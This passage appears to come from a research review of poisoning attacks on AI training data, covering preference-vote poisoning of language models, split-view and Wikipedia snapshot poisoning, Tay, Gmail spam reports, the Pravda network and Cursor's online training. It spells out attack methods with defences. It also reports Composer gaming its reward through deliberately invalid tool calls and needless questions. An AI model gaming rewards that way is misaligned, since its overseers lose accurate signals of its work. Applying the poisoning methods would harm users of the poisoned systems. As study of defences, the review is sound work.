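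About 100 poisoned ratings were enough to produce a statistically significant effect on the financial questions. When Hillel and colleagues mixed the poisoned ratings with 100 times as many ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73 per cent of the time. As with backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the total.

A standard model of preferences helps explain when dilution would work. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

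1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores of the two answers. If 90 per cent of votes on a pair favour A, training settles at d = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 in favour of A, so a hostile 10 per cent can't reverse the result. But if attackers are the only people who vote on a topic, no honest votes hold d in place, and a million votes on other topics may make little difference. Obscure subjects should therefore be easier targets than popular ones, although Hillel and colleagues did not test this by adding honest votes on the same questions.

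The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 poisoned ratings, the model produced insecure code in 60 per cent of cases, but on the invented animal and the financial news it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16 per cent of its answers were poisoned in a preliminary test. An attacker who could write the training answers directly achieved 93 per cent on open questions with the main dataset, so restricting users to votes removed most of the attack's power over factual claims.

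The training method also mattered. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11 per cent on two-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones. This is far smaller than the effect with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The difference suggests that the choice of training method could be a useful defence.

There are two other reasons for caution. The training data was a simulated record of user activity, with prepared true and false answers, not live conversations. Although Hillel and colleagues call the changes persistent, they did not follow the poisoned run with a round of clean feedback.

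Attackers who can alter a preference dataset directly are more powerful. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted harmful behaviour through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5 per cent of the data, while methods using PPO required at least 4 per cent. The weak DPO result from Hillel and colleagues is not directly comparable, because their attacker could not rewrite the dataset and planted no trigger.

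Theorists have studied how many preferences an attacker must add. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) defines the problem as finding the smallest set that, combined with the existing data, trains a model to behave within a chosen distance of the attacker's target. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), existing theory shows that this set may have to be large. Small attacks can still succeed at narrower goals, such as changing the answer to one obscure question, which is much easier than producing a complete target behaviour.

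### An attacker who watches each release

The table compares the feedback experiments by what the attacker could do and how often.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison | Training rounds | Does the attacker change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 ratings in the main test | One | No |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Part of a fixed preference dataset | From 0.5% for DPO | One | No |
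| Sanderson and colleagues | Example answers and preferences | 0.5% and 1% in the strongest split | Two or three stages of one model | No |

No published experiment, with either web text or user feedback, appears to have tested an attacker who poisons one release of a language model, studies the result and then changes the poison for the next release. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a travel agent whose preferences shift over time because a network of fake accounts keeps rewarding one dishonest airline-ticket provider.

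Some research covers models that learn from feedback as it arrives. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues on protecting such models from hostile preferences. Bose and colleagues' certificate for HelpSteer also allows for an adaptive attacker, but it covers only a linear reward model. Neither replaces a test over several releases in which each update is large and other users' feedback changes between releases.

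Watching each release would probably help an attacker who casts votes more than one who plants web pages. Hillel and colleagues' results varied widely with the topic and training method, and an outsider would struggle to predict which false claims the model would adopt. After seeing the new model, the voting attacker could move votes from claims that failed to ones that were starting to work. Someone planting a backdoor in web text could learn from a release that 100 documents were too few, but could avoid this problem by planting 500 at the start, if extra documents are easy to plant and don't attract attention.

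A useful experiment would run perhaps five rounds of feedback and give a one-shot, a scheduled and an adaptive attacker the same total number of votes. Comparing warm starts with retraining from the original model would show whether old votes keep their effect. A realistic experiment would also need honest users who vote on some of the same questions, because their votes could undo the attacker's work between releases.

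## What has been seen in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers know exactly what the attacker did and can compare the poisoned model with a clean one. Outsiders studying a commercial product rarely have that knowledge or a clean model for comparison. To show that an adaptive attack on the product had succeeded, they would need evidence that the attacker injected data repeatedly, observed the system, changed later injections in response, and measurably changed a trained model. The table compares three well-known cases against these four criteria.

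| Case | Repeated injections? | Observed the system? | Changed the input in response? | Measurably changed a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports to Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes, but perhaps by different groups | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Offensive prompts to Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes, through its public replies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Web pages of the Pravda network, since 2022 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

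### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and spammers can use these reports to influence a filter that learns from them. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

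He doesn't say whether the filter changed, or whether the spammers adjusted their reports after seeing how it responded. The four attempts could have come from four groups that each tried once. He does say that attackers constantly probe classifiers with new messages, and a spammer with a Gmail account can easily check whether a test message reaches the inbox. But spammers also send test messages to find wording that gets past the current filter, which involves no poisoning.

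To defend against this kind of attack, Bursztein recommends that developers limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and require the new one to pass a fixed test on carefully chosen examples. The fixed test matters most against a gradual attack. If each weekly update makes the filter miss one percentage point more of some type of spam, every comparison with the previous week looks harmless, but after 20 weeks the filter misses 20 percentage points more. A fixed test can reveal the total change, provided it includes that type of spam.

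He also advises developers to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay it. This would do little against a one-shot attacker, but it would make an adaptive one slower and less accurate.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute, so the attackers could see their results almost immediately.

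It is much less clear what Tay learned from them. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised without explaining how the attack worked. Many people believed that when a user told Tay to "repeat after me", the chatbot echoed what followed and also added it to its vocabulary.

Tay could have echoed a user's words without learning anything. It might instead have stored phrases and reused them in other conversations, or Microsoft's software might have updated the model's parameters during the day. If Tay sent an offensive phrase to someone who had never typed it, that would rule out a simple echo, but the phrase could still have come from stored text or the original training data. The tweets are also an imperfect record of what the model did, because some observers suspected that Microsoft was editing them, pointing to almost identical replies about Gamergate, an online controversy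 over video games.

The public record shows that users manipulated Tay's output, but not that they changed a trained model. People still often describe Tay as a case of data poisoning.

### Buying a share of a web dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider could poison the large public datasets that developers use. They measured what an attacker could do but placed no poison themselves, so the paper is a feasibility study rather than a record of attacks.

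Carlini and colleagues call their first method split-view poisoning. It exploits datasets that list web addresses and captions instead of containing the images. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download each image from its original website. Some of those websites' domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can put any image at the listed address. The dataset's maintainers saw the original image, but later users download the replacement.

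They calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The table gives five of their examples.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
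| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, since its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

An attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To test whether that would be enough to attack a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. They changed only images whose domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, and left the captions unchanged. The model misclassified a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. In a separate test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

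They also bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests for images, returning a "file not found" error each time. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who owns a domain can keep changing the images it hosts and can see in the server's logs when someone downloads them. To adapt to the model, the attacker would also need to find out who trained on the images and how the resulting system behaved, which the logs don't show.

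### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if someone reverts it on the live site an hour later.

Each snapshot takes nearly a day and copies the articles in a predictable order at a steady speed. If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after it started, the next one will probably take about five hours to reach it too. Using this rule, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

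An attacker who edits too early risks having the edit reverted before the snapshot, while one who edits too late misses it. About 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour, so many badly timed edits could survive. Combining the two risks gave the estimate that Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite, which is that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. Across the other languages in the study, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues expect that limits on editing and bans on accounts would keep a real attacker well below these rates, but an attacker with a narrow goal would need to alter only a few articles. In both cases, the attacker times edits to the snapshot schedule rather than adapting them.

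### Which weaknesses developers have fixed

According to the May 2024 version of the paper, the maintainers of six datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so a downloader can reject any image that differs from the original. The six are Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added hash checking to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, but users have to turn it on.

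Checking images against their original hashes rejects many harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress images. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions 3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would have to discard the other 1.8 million. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

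For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5 per cent of them from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, which would catch 90 per cent of bad edits, up from 50 per cent with a five-minute wait. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either solution.

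### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few readers; one of its English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month. This led the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, to suspect that the network was writing for AI systems instead of people, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". The project's researchers claim only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

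The best-known figures come from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chose 15 false claims the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34 per cent of answers, refuted it in 48 per cent and gave no useful answer in 18 per cent.

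In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result when they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from Manchester and Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

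The two studies' results differ much more for false claims than for links, so the gap in false claims probably has more to do with the questions and scoring than with how often chatbots found the network's pages. NewsGuard designed a third of its questions to elicit misinformation, and it counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no and counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also ran their test in April 2025, after NewsGuard published its findings, so some companies may already have made changes.

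NewsGuard's 34 per cent also doesn't measure the network's own influence. The network republishes claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found them on the original sites. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim didn't link to the network. That doesn't prove the network had no influence on them, because two of the chatbots never cite sources.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the links result from "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. None of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to the network. Links appeared in 14 of 160 answers to questions borrowed from NewsGuard, and in 20 of another 160 answers to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Only four of these 34 answers used the links to support a false claim.

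This is good evidence about when chatbots cite the network, but weaker evidence about whether anyone is trying to manipulate them. A deliberate campaign would also work best on topics with few competing sources, just as hostile votes have the most effect on a topic that nobody else votes on. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target these data voids but doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

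### Retrieving a page is different from training on it

Both studies mainly show what chatbots find when they search the web. In live retrieval, the software finds relevant pages and adds their text to the user's question. The model's parameters stay the same, and if the developer blocks a page, its influence ends with the next search. Training on a page changes the parameters, so the effect can persist after the page has disappeared.

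To show that the network's pages had changed a model, someone could turn off web search, ask the same questions, and compare the answers with those of a similar model trained without those pages. Counting links can't show such a change. NewsGuard's report describes the network as infiltrating "retrieved data", but then explains the danger in terms of training data, which its audit didn't measure.

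The Pravda network's pages could also enter training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. The network has millions of articles available, far more than the few hundred documents that planted a backdoor in experiments. But those backdoors used rare triggers, whereas plenty of reliable text contradicts the network's better-known claims.

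Retrieval also gives an attacker faster feedback than training does. The network's operators could publish an article, ask a chatbot about it once search engines had indexed it, and rewrite the article if the chatbot's answer didn't use it. NewsGuard says the network keeps adding new domains, which might be a response to blocking or just expansion.

### Products that learn from users within hours

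Feedback from training is usually much slower, but some products now update within a day. Cursor's code editor has an AI feature, Tab, that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that Cursor trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, an attacker could see the effects of four or five updates in a day, compared with about one a week in Nelson's replayed network traffic.

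Jain calls this approach unusual. He says most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' work, and release a new model only every few months. This is Cursor's description of its competitors in September 2025, so it is weaker evidence than what Cursor reports about itself.

Jain's simplified version of the training reward shows how users could influence Tab. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets 0 if it suggests nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

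0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore encourages suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose honest users accept a certain bad suggestion 20 per cent of the time, and attackers, who always accept it, provide a fraction ε of the responses. The acceptance rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8ε, which exceeds 25 per cent when ε exceeds 6.25 per cent.

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a million hostile requests would be only 0.25 per cent of a day's total. But an attacker might supply far more than 6 per cent of the responses about a rarely used piece of software. Like the voters in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the attacker can only reward suggestions that the model already produces. Cursor's real reward is also more complicated than the one in this example.

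Cursor's posts show that live training can teach a model something its developers didn't intend, though they describe no such attack. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward to correct both.

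Cursor also tests each new version before release. These tests should catch a general loss of coding ability, but a version that has learned one bad suggestion about one obscure program could easily pass. Frequent updates help the defender too, since Cursor can replace a bad version within hours once somebody notices it.

### Why a successful attack might go unreported

Carlini and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had carried out a real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They looked for signs of split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found no malicious changes, but more than 4 million domains hosted at least one altered image, and they could examine only a few thousand.

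Even a developer with full access to the data might not recognise an attack. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and in Nelson's experiments the poisoned detector produced fewer false alarms than usual. If the developer finds suspicious data, measuring its effect may require training a second model without it, which is very expensive for a large language model.

Proving that the attacker adapted is harder still. A company's records may show that the false reports changed after an update, but not whether the attacker was responding to the update or had planned the change months earlier. The company also has reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account could embarrass it and show other attackers what worked.

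Publicity can also make a campaign look more effective than it was. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets. An attempt that attracts attention may have achieved nothing, and there may be more effective ones that nobody noticed.

We can't estimate how common successful adaptive poisoning is from the number of public reports, because nobody knows what share of successful attacks becomes public. Suppose developers detect 5 per cent of successful attacks and disclose 20 per cent of those they detect, so that 1 per cent become public. The probability of seeing no reports would then be about 90 per cent (0.99^10) after ten successful attacks and 37 per cent after 100. If half of all successful attacks became public, the probability of seeing no reports after ten would be about 0.1 per cent.
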